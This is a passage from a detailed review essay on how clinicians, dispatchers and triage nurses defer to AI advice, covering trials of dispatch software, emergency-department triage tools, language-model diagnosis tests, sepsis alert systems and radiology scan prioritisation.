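| First answer | Recommendation | Kept first answer | Changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 29 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 26 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 51 | 15 |

Providers changed only 2 of 31 right answers (6%) after seeing wrong advice. Their first and final answers were a minute or two apart, so ordinary inconsistency is less of a problem here than in the pathology experiment. In another 12 decisions, providers had not yet answered when the wrong recommendation appeared, and they followed it in six. That is close to the error rate without AI, so there is no sign that the recommendation misled them.

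The second row shows false confirmation, where a wrong recommendation agrees with a provider's wrong answer. Providers almost never corrected these answers, but they corrected 23% of wrong answers when a right recommendation contradicted them. Most of the 26 confirmed mistakes would have happened without any AI, so the harm was losing the roughly one-in-four chance that a right recommendation would have led to a correction. These small numbers suggest that when experts have already made up their minds, advice does more harm by leaving mistakes in place than by creating new ones.

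These providers deferred too little, if anything. When their answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, they kept their answer in 51 of 66 cases. Twelve of the 35 providers later said they had ignored the recommendations.

All the cases had a time limit, so Mastrianni and colleagues can't show how the limit affected decisions. It was probably mild, since time ran out in only 8 of 816 decisions. By comparison, physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) took a median of 106 seconds over each written case. The trauma providers gave about half of their first answers before hearing any examination findings, and in 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they had moved on before it appeared. In an emergency, clinicians may have already acted by the time they receive advice given only once information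 is complete.

### Dispatchers with real patients

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the deadline for triage nurses or paramedics given AI advice. The closest evidence comes from ambulance dispatch centres, where staff triage patients by telephone under real time pressure that researchers don't control.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in two Swedish regions. The trial covered 1,245 occasions when an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. On half of these occasions, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score and showed whether its confidence was high or low. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and decided where to send the ambulance.

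The researchers counted a decision as right if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst. Dispatchers were right 68.3% of the time with the score and 62.5% without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Before the trial, the researchers had estimated that the staff would be right 65.3% of the time and the model alone 70.3%, so even complete deference to the score could not have raised accuracy much further.

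*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen et al., 2021) tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and warned dispatchers of possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the warning in a random half of the calls that triggered one. They recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the warning and 90.5% without it, which was not a significant difference. They were no faster with the warning either, although the model flagged arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them.

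Dispatchers who saw the warning still missed 22 arrests that the model had flagged, but this isn't clear evidence of underreliance, because only 17.8% of warnings were correct. The share was even lower when the dispatcher had listened to the call and disagreed. Across both halves of the trial, the model flagged 54 arrests that dispatchers missed, but it also raised 1,519 false alarms to which they had not sent a full emergency response, so only about 3.4% of the warnings they disagreed with were correct. Following every such warning would have meant 28 needless emergency responses for each extra arrest recognised.

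Under the decision rule for the hurried nurse, that is worthwhile if missing a cardiac arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. Many people would say it is, because the patient may die without prompt chest compressions. If so, the dispatchers should have deferred more, but they could not easily have known this from warnings that were mostly false.

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found only two randomised trials among 18 studies published since 2021, and their descriptions of those trials match the two discussed here. They judged one trial to be at high risk of bias and the other to raise some concerns.

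Without timed trials of triage staff to draw on, writers on emergency care have borrowed findings from other settings. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in ambulance services, states that people rely on AI more when they have had less time to look at the problem, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time after seeing its advice. The first claim fits the face-matching experiment, but the second seems to conflict with the results of Cao and colleagues, whose participants followed the AI more when they had longer to reconsider.

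There is better evidence that a deadline makes unaided clinicians less accurate. *The PERFORM Study* tested trainee doctors and language models on written cases in obstetrics and gynaecology. Under time limits, the trainees' accuracy fell from 73.2% to 49.6% and the models' from 76.9% to 67.5%, so the models' lead grew from about 4 percentage points to 18. The trainees therefore had far more to gain from deferring when hurried, but they received no advice from the models, so the study could not test whether they would have taken it.

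## Emergency-department triage scores in daily use

Nurses in three emergency departments in the northeastern United States see an AI model's triage suggestion for every patient. The departments adopted the tool one at a time between May 2021 and April 2023. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after, covering 174,648 visits in total. They describe their study as the first to show real effects of AI in triage.

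### What the nurses saw and what they entered

The tool, described by Levin and colleagues, uses a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. Each department has a version fitted to its own patients. To explain a suggestion, the software uses a method called Shapley values to calculate how much each input raised or lowered the patient's risk, then puts the result into words. For example, the nurse might read that a patient's age and low oxygen level raised the risk.

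The nurse then marked whether they agreed with the suggestion and entered their own level, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length. The tool prompted the nurse for a response on every arrival, whereas a sepsis alert interrupts staff about only some patients. The nurse answered after seeing the suggestion, so the hospital has no record of what they would have chosen without it.

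### More critically ill patients found, fewer patients called urgent

| | Before the tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients identified at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Before the tool was introduced, nurses missed 21.2% of the patients who went on to need critical care. Afterwards they missed 16.9%, a fall of about a fifth. They also used the two most urgent levels less often, so they didn't catch more critically ill patients just by calling more people urgent. The fall must reflect better sorting or a change in the patients.

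Nurses did not get better at identifying patients who needed emergency surgery, even though the model estimates that risk separately. This may be because its inputs do not include examination findings such as a rigid, tender abdomen.

The largest change was in levels 4 and 5, whose share of patients rose by nearly half. This is the best evidence in the study that nurses followed the tool, which bases levels 3, 4 and 5 on the probability of admission rather than the handbook's count of resources. If nurses had used the tool only to correct mistakes in applying the handbook, a shift this large would mean they had previously assigned a great many patients too urgent a level. More probably, many of them accepted the tool's definition of level 4. They would then be deferring to the tool about what the level means, rather than about how sick a patient is, which could be sensible if patients who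 will go home do well in the fast track.

Chest pain became more common among the low-urgency patients, and shortness of breath among the high-urgency ones. Most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack, so rating more of them as low-urgency could be right. However, the study's outcomes would not show every mistake. Critical care meant intensive care or death in hospital, and emergency surgery meant an operation in an operating suite within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge the patient. If a nurse had given the 58-year-old with a tight chest a 4, and he had gone home and died that night, neither outcome would have included him, because Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the department.

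The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Critically ill patients gained the most, reaching critical care more than two hours sooner. The triage level seems unlikely to account for all of that gain, because nurses already send most of these patients straight in and the wait for intensive care depends heavily on whether a bed is free.

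The study was not randomised, which is a serious weakness because it compared the six months before each launch with the six months after, and these fall in opposite halves of the year. For the department that started in May 2021, the earlier period would have begun in late November 2020 and covered a pandemic winter, while the later one ran through summer and autumn. Staff training, new colleagues and the attention that comes with any new system could also have improved triage. Because the launches were staggered, comparing departments that had the tool with those still waiting for it in the same months could remove some of this doubt.

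The manufacturer funded the study. Scott Levin, one of its authors, helped to develop the tool at Johns Hopkins University and then worked for Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, according to the author note to Hinson and Levin's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*. The figures may still be right, but a replication by people with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence than a larger study by the same group.

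Hospitals also have a financial stake. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. In both estimates, the gain comes from treating more patients, which the fast track for levels 4 and 5 helps a department do. A manager who wants nurses to accept the tool's downgrades may therefore have a financial reason as well as a clinical one.

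### Nurses who agreed more did better

Taylor and colleagues also divided the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses with high agreement generally outperformed the tool alone, while those with low agreement did worse than it on every measure. This does not establish that agreement makes nurses better or that the second group should have deferred more.

Some arithmetic shows what the finding does establish. Where nurse and tool choose the same level, they are right or wrong together, so only disagreements can separate them:

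nurse's accuracy − tool's accuracy = share of patients only the nurse gets right − share only the tool gets right

Suppose a triage tool is right about 80 of 100 patients. One nurse disagrees with it about 12 of them. The nurse is right about 8 of those and the tool about 4, so the nurse is right about 84 patients overall. A second nurse disagrees with the tool about 35 patients. This nurse is right about 10 of those, the tool about 20 and neither about 5, so the nurse is right about 70 patients overall.

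A nurse who always deferred to the tool would score 80. The high-agreement nurses scored higher than the tool, so they must have been right more often than wrong when they disagreed with it. The low-agreement nurses were more often wrong when they disagreed, so on the outcomes measured they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. This supports deference for that group, but a campaign to raise their agreement rate might not help. If the second nurse gave up 10 disagreements, and those were the 10 the nurse was right about, the nurse's score would fall from 70 to 60.

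The finding also can't establish that agreeing with the tool made nurses more accurate. Even if no nurse looked at the tool's output, more accurate nurses would tend to agree with it more often. For example, if the tool is correct for 80% of patients and its errors are independent of the nurse's, it and a nurse who is correct for 90% will both be correct for 72% of patients. For a nurse who is correct for 60%, the figure is 48%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (clinical decision support, the tool).

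Nurses also see different patients. A nurse whose shifts are mostly sprains and sore throats will agree with almost any competent tool and will also look accurate.

Many of the same nurses must have triaged patients without the tool in the six months before the launch, and the hospitals probably have the data. If the high-agreement nurses were already better then, skill explains at least part of the gap. If the two groups performed equally well before the launch and the gap appeared afterwards, the way they used the tool is a more likely cause.

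Out of every 1,000 patients who needed critical care, nurses using the tool still missed 169. In some of these cases, the tool had assigned level 1 or 2 and a nurse had changed it to a less urgent level, which is underreliance. In others, the tool had assigned a level that was not urgent enough and the nurse had accepted it, which may be overreliance. A hospital could compare the sizes of these two groups to judge whether its nurses defer too much or too little.

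### Nurse and model side by side at Mount Sinai

The decision rule for a hurried nurse depends on how accurate the nurse is without the model, which Taylor's study does not report. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured this at six hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses predicted at the end of triage, yes or no, whether the patient would be admitted, without seeing a model's prediction. The researchers then ran a model on the same 46,912 visits.

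Nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, at a threshold of 30%. The model missed about 540 fewer of the 9,123 admissions than the nurses did and raised about 1,200 fewer false alarms.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because only 19% of these patients were admitted. Predicting "not admitted" for every patient would have been right 80.6% of the time, one point below the nurses. With its threshold raised to 90%, the model was 81.3% accurate but found fewer than 4% of admissions. Sensitivity is more useful. It was 64.8% for the nurses and 70.8% for the model, which also had higher specificity.

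Nover and colleagues then combined the model's predictions with the nurses' and found no gain in accuracy. The combination was right 86.2% of the time, against 86.7% for the model alone at a threshold of 50%. They wonder whether keeping a human in the loop is the right approach to predicting admissions.

The result does not support a claim that strong, because the model already used the nurse's judgement. Its inputs included the text of the triage note and the urgency level the nurse had just assigned, which was among its three strongest predictors. A further opinion from the same nurse will therefore rarely add much. A fair comparison would use a model without the nurse's urgency level or note.

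The way they were combined was also crude. Each side cast a vote, and the combined system predicted admission if more than half the votes supported it. If there were only two votes, the nurse could veto a predicted admission but never add one. Bayes' rule would instead use the nurse's answer to adjust the model's estimate. A nurse's "yes" was 4.5 times as common among admitted patients as among the others, so if it were independent evidence, it would raise a model's estimate of 30% to 66%, while a "no" would lower it to 15%. The true effect must be smaller because the evidence overlaps, but voting can't measure it.

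A yes-or-no answer also doesn't record how confident the nurse is. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses predicted admission correctly 68.9% of the time. The nurses did worse than a simple scoring tool overall, but better than it when they were sure. Cameron's group suggested following the score unless the nurse is certain.

Being studied may also have affected the answers. Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*, criticise studies of this kind because people who know that researchers are watching may behave differently. They instead used routine records of 134,891 visits in Ontario. Another problem is that the likelihood of admission doesn't show how urgently a patient needs care. An old man with a broken hip will stay in hospital but can wait an hour, while a young woman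 with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment immediately but may be home by evening. A nurse who deferred to an admission score when deciding who goes first could therefore put patients in the wrong order, even if the score predicted admission accurately.

### What the combined studies predict

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published by the end of 2025. They pooled four studies on predicting critical care or deterioration in adults and found an AUC of 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The studies differed so much that a new hospital could expect an AUC anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that compared an AI-assisted model with conventional triage on the same patients, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

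Ashour and El-Banna also estimate that, in practice, there might be 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. If the low figures belong together and the high figures do too, there are between three and four extra false escalations for each avoided miss. In the worked example, a miss counted as nine times as bad as a false escalation, so this trade is clearly worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile in the least favourable combination, 12 fewer misses and 120 more false escalations, because that is ten false escalations for each avoided miss.

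These scenarios are calculated from assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and no department has observed them. They also provide little information about how nurses would respond. The model's suggestions escalate patients only if someone acts on them, so a department whose nurses override half of the extra flags would avoid fewer misses but also make fewer false escalations. Taylor's departments did not trade more false escalations for fewer misses, since they found more critically ill patients while classifying fewer people as urgent. The projection may be too pessimistic, or the before-and-after comparison may overstate the tool's benefit.

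Few studies could settle how much staff defer to AI risk scores in daily emergency triage. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, Hong, Crowder and colleagues review tools for nurse-led triage and describe the tools' integration into nursing work and effect on patients as poorly defined.

### Crowding and the missing record of overrides

Errors occur in triage without AI, and they do more harm when there is a queue. *Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation*, Chan and Gruber's study of triage nurses in 108 emergency departments, reports a striking number of inversions, in which a sicker patient waits longer than a healthier one. An inversion that adds a few minutes to the sicker patient's wait when the waiting room is empty can add hours when 20 people are waiting. Nover and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care patients in which 12.9% of those admitted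 from the emergency department without delay died, compared with 17.4% of those whose admission was delayed, although the delayed patients may have differed in other ways.

Disagreements between nurse and tool therefore matter more when the department is crowded. With two people waiting, it hardly matters whether a man with chest pain is scored 2 or 3, since he will see a doctor soon either way, and a nurse who accepts the 3 without much thought does little harm. In a full department, a 3 may mean he waits several hours, but moving him up to a 2 makes everyone he passes wait longer. Wrongly accepting the 3 and wrongly overriding it both do more harm in a full department, where the nurse also has the least time to avoid either mistake.

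How full the hospital is may also affect the outcome the tool predicts, because a doctor's decision to admit a borderline patient can depend on how many beds are free. A model trained on past admissions reflects decisions made at past occupancy levels, so its estimates may become less accurate when the hospital is fuller or emptier than it was then. Predictions of critical care are probably less affected than predictions of ordinary admission, but intensive-care beds run short too.

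After the launch, each of Taylor's departments saw an average of about 169 patients a day, up from 154. Visits rose by 9.6% while the median stay fell by 6.1%, so the departments held roughly 3% more patients at any moment than before. Levin and colleagues say that the tool's efficiency made room for the extra visits, but a 5% saving in time makes room for only about 5% more patients. The rest of the increase must have had another cause, perhaps patients returning after staying away during the pandemic.

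No published study of an AI triage tool appears to report how often nurses agree with the tool by hour of the day or by number of patients waiting. These figures could show whether nurses defer more when they are busy. Their absence is surprising, because the software logs each suggestion and response with a timestamp, and the hospital knows how many people were in the waiting room.

Sicker or simpler patients may arrive at busy times, so a rise in agreement with the score could reflect easier cases rather than greater deference. It would help to compare the same nurse's decisions on similar patients at quiet and crowded times, particularly when the crowding happened by chance, as when three ambulances arrive together. Researchers would also have to measure whether the nurse's disagreements with the score were right less often at busy times, since a rise in agreement could then be justified.

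### Language models at the triage desk

The models described so far turn a fixed list of inputs into a probability. A language model can read the nurse's free-text note and answer in fluent prose, and some researchers now propose using one as a second opinion at triage.

The most widely reported test is in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the written records of 76 emergency-department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, to two experienced doctors and to OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024. The doctors and the model each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the visit. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could almost never tell whether a list came from a doctor or the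 model.

| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The o1 model led the better doctor by nine patients at triage and by two on admission. This fits the idea that advice is most useful when a person has the least information. Newer models have since replaced o1, so the gap may now be wider.

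The comparison was less like triage than the headlines suggested. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), shows that the two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency physicians, and that every patient had been admitted, which left out the sprains and sore throats that fill most waiting rooms. The model also read the triage nurse's note, presumptive diagnosis and urgency level, so it built on the nurse's work rather than replacing it. The task was to name the disease, whereas a triage nurse has to decide how long the patient can wait. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre more on triage and immediate management than on diagnostic accuracy.

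A model's ability to list the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss is more relevant to triage. In a separate set of teaching cases, an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses from the first presentation, which was not significantly better than doctors or an older model.

The emergency-room experiment can't show whether doctors would have deferred to the model, because nobody in it saw the model's answers. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggests that doctors may have been deferring unconsciously in another part of the paper. On questions about managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone (42%) and above doctors without it (34%). Similar averages are weak evidence of deference, because doctors can score the same as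 a model while giving different answers. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, whose diagnostic cases the paper reuses, doctors gained little from a model that did far better alone, which suggests they deferred little.

Tests on triage itself give mixed results. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used real triage records and found that agreement with the reference levels ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The models were overconfident, and their answers were unstable in 23% of cases, so a nurse who asked the same model twice might get a 2 and then a 3. This complicates any rule about deference, because it is unclear which answer the nurse should defer to.

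Which AI model assigns the triage level can matter more than whether a model or a nurse assigns it. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a 2026 study of about 1,500 children, ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' triage level for 76.1% of patients, nurses for 53.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. Nurses would have agreed with the physicians much more often if they had deferred to ChatGPT 4o, but less often if they had deferred to Grok 3. Both models' answers sound equally confident, so only testing on local patients would reveal the difference.

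Some patients defer to AI advice before they reach the triage nurse. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses to written cases from ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. The system recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. For some cases of failing breathing or a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeking assessment within 24 to 48 hours. When relatives in a case played down the symptoms, borderline recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Patients who follow such advice do not appear in hospital triage data.

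### Labels that move a patient down the queue

Wording matters in hospital records too. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas published a test of this in October 2026, and Alexander (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. The researchers used real records from two American hospitals to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked several language models which patient to see first, then added one detail to the record of the patient who later got worse and asked again.

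With neutral records, the models picked the right patient at a rate well above chance. Results varied widely between models, but at worst, describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched their choice to the wrong patient in 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in 9.5%. Across 221,556 comparisons and 18 kinds of detail, race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

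Some of these reversals could be noise, since language models can change their answers at random. Comparing phrasings helps to rule that out, because stigmatising words had a larger harmful effect than neutral words for the same fact in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), which used written cases, also found that stigmatising language in notes shifts models' clinical decisions.

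The models chose between two patients rather than ranking a full waiting room, and no hospital was using them to decide who went first. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) stresses the parallel with human judgement, and that parallel makes the result important for deference. Staff write labels such as "frequent visitor" and tend to take the patients who carry them less seriously. A nurse who sees that label and leans towards a 4 may then see a 4 from a model given the same words. The model's score would falsely confirm the nurse's judgement, because both would reflect the same prejudice.

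Unaided triage already has errors of this kind. ACEP Now reports that in Sax and colleagues' study of 5.3 million visits, mistriage was especially likely for Black patients, people from poorer neighbourhoods and those with complicated medical histories. A model that ignored race but was influenced by labels in the record would correct some of these errors and repeat others. Jarrett and colleagues recommend that hospitals test any triage model against their own past patients' outcomes, with and without such details in the record. Until a hospital has done so, a nurse has good reason to look again at a labelled patient whom the model ranks low, even when deferring to the model is the right policy for nearly everyone else.

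## Hospital alarms and reordered scan queues

A triage nurse has to respond to the software's suggestion before the patient can move on. Elsewhere in the hospital, software that monitors patients for sepsis or sudden deterioration interrupts a nurse or doctor with an alert, which they can ignore. Radiology software moves suspicious scans to the front of the list, and the radiologist opens whichever comes first, often without deciding anything about the order.

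### Two sepsis systems and how staff received them

Early antibiotics save lives in sepsis, but its first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. EHRIntelligence reported that the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% around the first COVID-19 case, as Jercich reported in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, while staff had less time to respond to them.

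In 2021, researchers at Michigan published the first widely noticed test of the model by people outside the company. The model had raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Mirugwe (2026) writes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that it also missed two-thirds of cases. On another measure Mirugwe cites, the model scored 87% overall but only 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from data showing that doctors already suspected an infection. A doctor loses nothing by dismissing an alert that only reflects an existing suspicion, so a dismissed alert is not always a case of underreliance.

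In 2022, Johns Hopkins researchers published studies of a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which issued alerts only after detecting a sign of organ damage. Over two years in five hospitals, it flagged about 7% of 469,419 patient visits. Staff entered an assessment for 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases.

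At the Yale hospitals, by contrast, the Epic model fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 times a day, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. These figures come from the *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* by AgileMD, which sells a competing score. Acknowledging an alert is also different from assessing a patient, so the comparison with TREWS is rough. The 13% figure does not show which alerts staff acknowledged. They would have acknowledged about 13% of the correct ones if they chose at random, but may have acknowledged nearly all of them if they could recognise correct alerts at a glance.

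### How a rare illness produces mostly false alarms

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits in four American health systems, and it beat the original in all of them. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, where 4.1% of the patients they studied developed sepsis and the specificity was 83%, 1,000 patients divide up like this:

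| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 | 163 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 |

Only 25 of the 188 alerts, or 13%, are correct, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 23 to 1. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model could raise false alarms for only 2.6% of patients without sepsis, instead of 17%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, specificity was higher, at 96%, but fewer patients developed sepsis, only 1.8%, and four in five alerts were still false.

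This table counts each patient once, which makes the software look more accurate. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues also counted every high score, treating it as correct if sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that count, Michigan had 35 high scores for each correct one, and the other three systems had between 21 and 26. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap for the same model. Sepsis occurred in 14.5% of flagged patients, but only about 4% of the high scores were correct.

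Suppose a nurse receives 20 alerts in a shift and one in 35 is correct. If the alerts are independent, more than half of all shifts will have no correct alerts. Real alerts cluster on the same few patients, which makes the runs of false alarms longer. If each check takes three minutes, the nurse spends an hour and three-quarters on checks for every case found. That may be worthwhile on a quiet night, but not when several patients are waiting for pain relief. The nurse can't tell from an alert whether it is safe to skip, and a habit of dismissing alerts can continue after the rush ends, just as the volunteers who treated imaginary aliens kept working fast.

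Under the decision rule for a hurried nurse, an alert with a one-in-35 chance of being right is worth checking if missing the case is more than 34 times as bad as a needless check. A glance at the chart takes so little effort that many single alerts would pass this test, though few nurses could check every alert in a shift. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that this would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

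In the Johns Hopkins alert records, staff were less likely to assess a sepsis patient's alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, but a high number of admissions made no detectable difference. Frequent alerts may therefore strain staff attention more than frequent admissions do. Staff also dismissed correct alerts more often in the evening and at night. Those who had recently dealt with an alert were more likely to answer the next one, so repeated exposure to alerts does not always lead staff to neglect them. The effect may depend on whether the earlier alerts were worth answering.

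### What staff lose when they dismiss an alert

Clinicians who assessed a TREWS alert recorded whether they thought the patient had sepsis. They confirmed the alert for 71% of the patients whom the researchers later classified as septic, and for about 25% of the others. Their judgement therefore added a good deal of information to the alert. About half of the patients with a confirmed alert had sepsis, compared with about one in eight of those whose alert clinicians assessed but did not confirm.

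A one-in-eight risk of sepsis is still high, and about the same as the 13% for a Michigan patient with an Epic alert, although the two studies define sepsis differently. Most of the dismissals were right, but with a 10% threshold for action, these patients would still deserve another look later in the shift because sepsis develops over hours.

### Whether a prompt answer saves lives

When a clinician confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner. Their mortality was 18.7% lower than that of patients whose alerts nobody assessed in that time, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

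The two groups differ in more than response speed. A team that answers late may be overwhelmed, as Freethink notes, and an overwhelmed team gives worse care with or without an alert. Textbook cases are also easier to confirm. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians more often dismissed alerts for sepsis patients who lacked the usual symptoms, and doctors would probably have treated those patients later anyway. Severity can have the opposite effect, because staff go first to the patients who look worst, who are also the most likely to die. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but could adjust only for what the hospital had recorded.

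The Korean trial *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,906 ward admissions in which a model warned of a possible cardiac arrest. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48% of these admissions. Of the patients they reassessed or treated, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. Park and colleagues, some of whom work for the model's maker, present this as a benefit of acting on the alert.

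Those percentages represent about 15 and 31 patients. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond would apparently be counted in the group without a response. If that happened to eight of the 31, it would account for half of the difference. The hospital's rapid response team also worked only on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the analysis adjusted for the day of admission but not for the hour of the alert. Some of the unanswered alerts may have come at night, when fewer staff were available to prevent an arrest. But the patients who got a response had higher risk scores when the alert fired, which makes their lower arrest rate more impressive.

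Comparisons that ignore who answered the alert avoid this problem. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be nearly identical except for the alert. The risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. This result applies only to patients near the threshold, and part of it could reflect doctors coming to the bedside early, which made a rapid response call unnecessary.

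The strongest evidence on deaths comes from a trial that did not use AI. Researchers turned on sepsis alerts in random order across 45 wards in five hospitals, with 60,055 patients. According to Critical Care Reviews, the alert was based on qSOFA, a bedside rule that uses breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Staff with the alerts were 30% more likely to order a lactate test, which helps to detect sepsis, and about twice as likely to order fluids. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts.

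Alerts can evidently change what staff do, and the accuracy of the score may matter less than who receives it. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at Yale. AgileMD's score did best, though some of the researchers have ties to that company. Epic's Deterioration Index was among the worst, behind a score that a nurse can add up by hand. Yet when 11 hospitals in New Jersey sent the Epic score's highest warnings directly to rapid response teams, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The teams went to 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the hospitals also trained their staff, so the score may account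 for only part of the drop. Response teams do have an advantage over ward nurses, because answering such calls is their job.

The randomised trials show more modest gains in treatment speed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In another, at a Thai hospital where treatment was already fast, the median fell from 50 to 46 minutes.

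### Scans that move to the front of the queue

Many radiology departments read scans in the order they arrive, and the doctor's note about urgency is often vague or incomplete, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. Prioritisation software examines each image within minutes and moves suspected emergencies up. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* and *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* give these reporting times for head scans with a suspected or confirmed brain bleed:

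| Scans | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered as non-urgent, flagged by the software (median) | 512 | 19 |
| Outpatients, flagged (mean) | 674 | 70 |
| Inpatients, flagged (mean) | 390 | 352 |
| Emergency department, a separate study (mean) | 75 | 69 |

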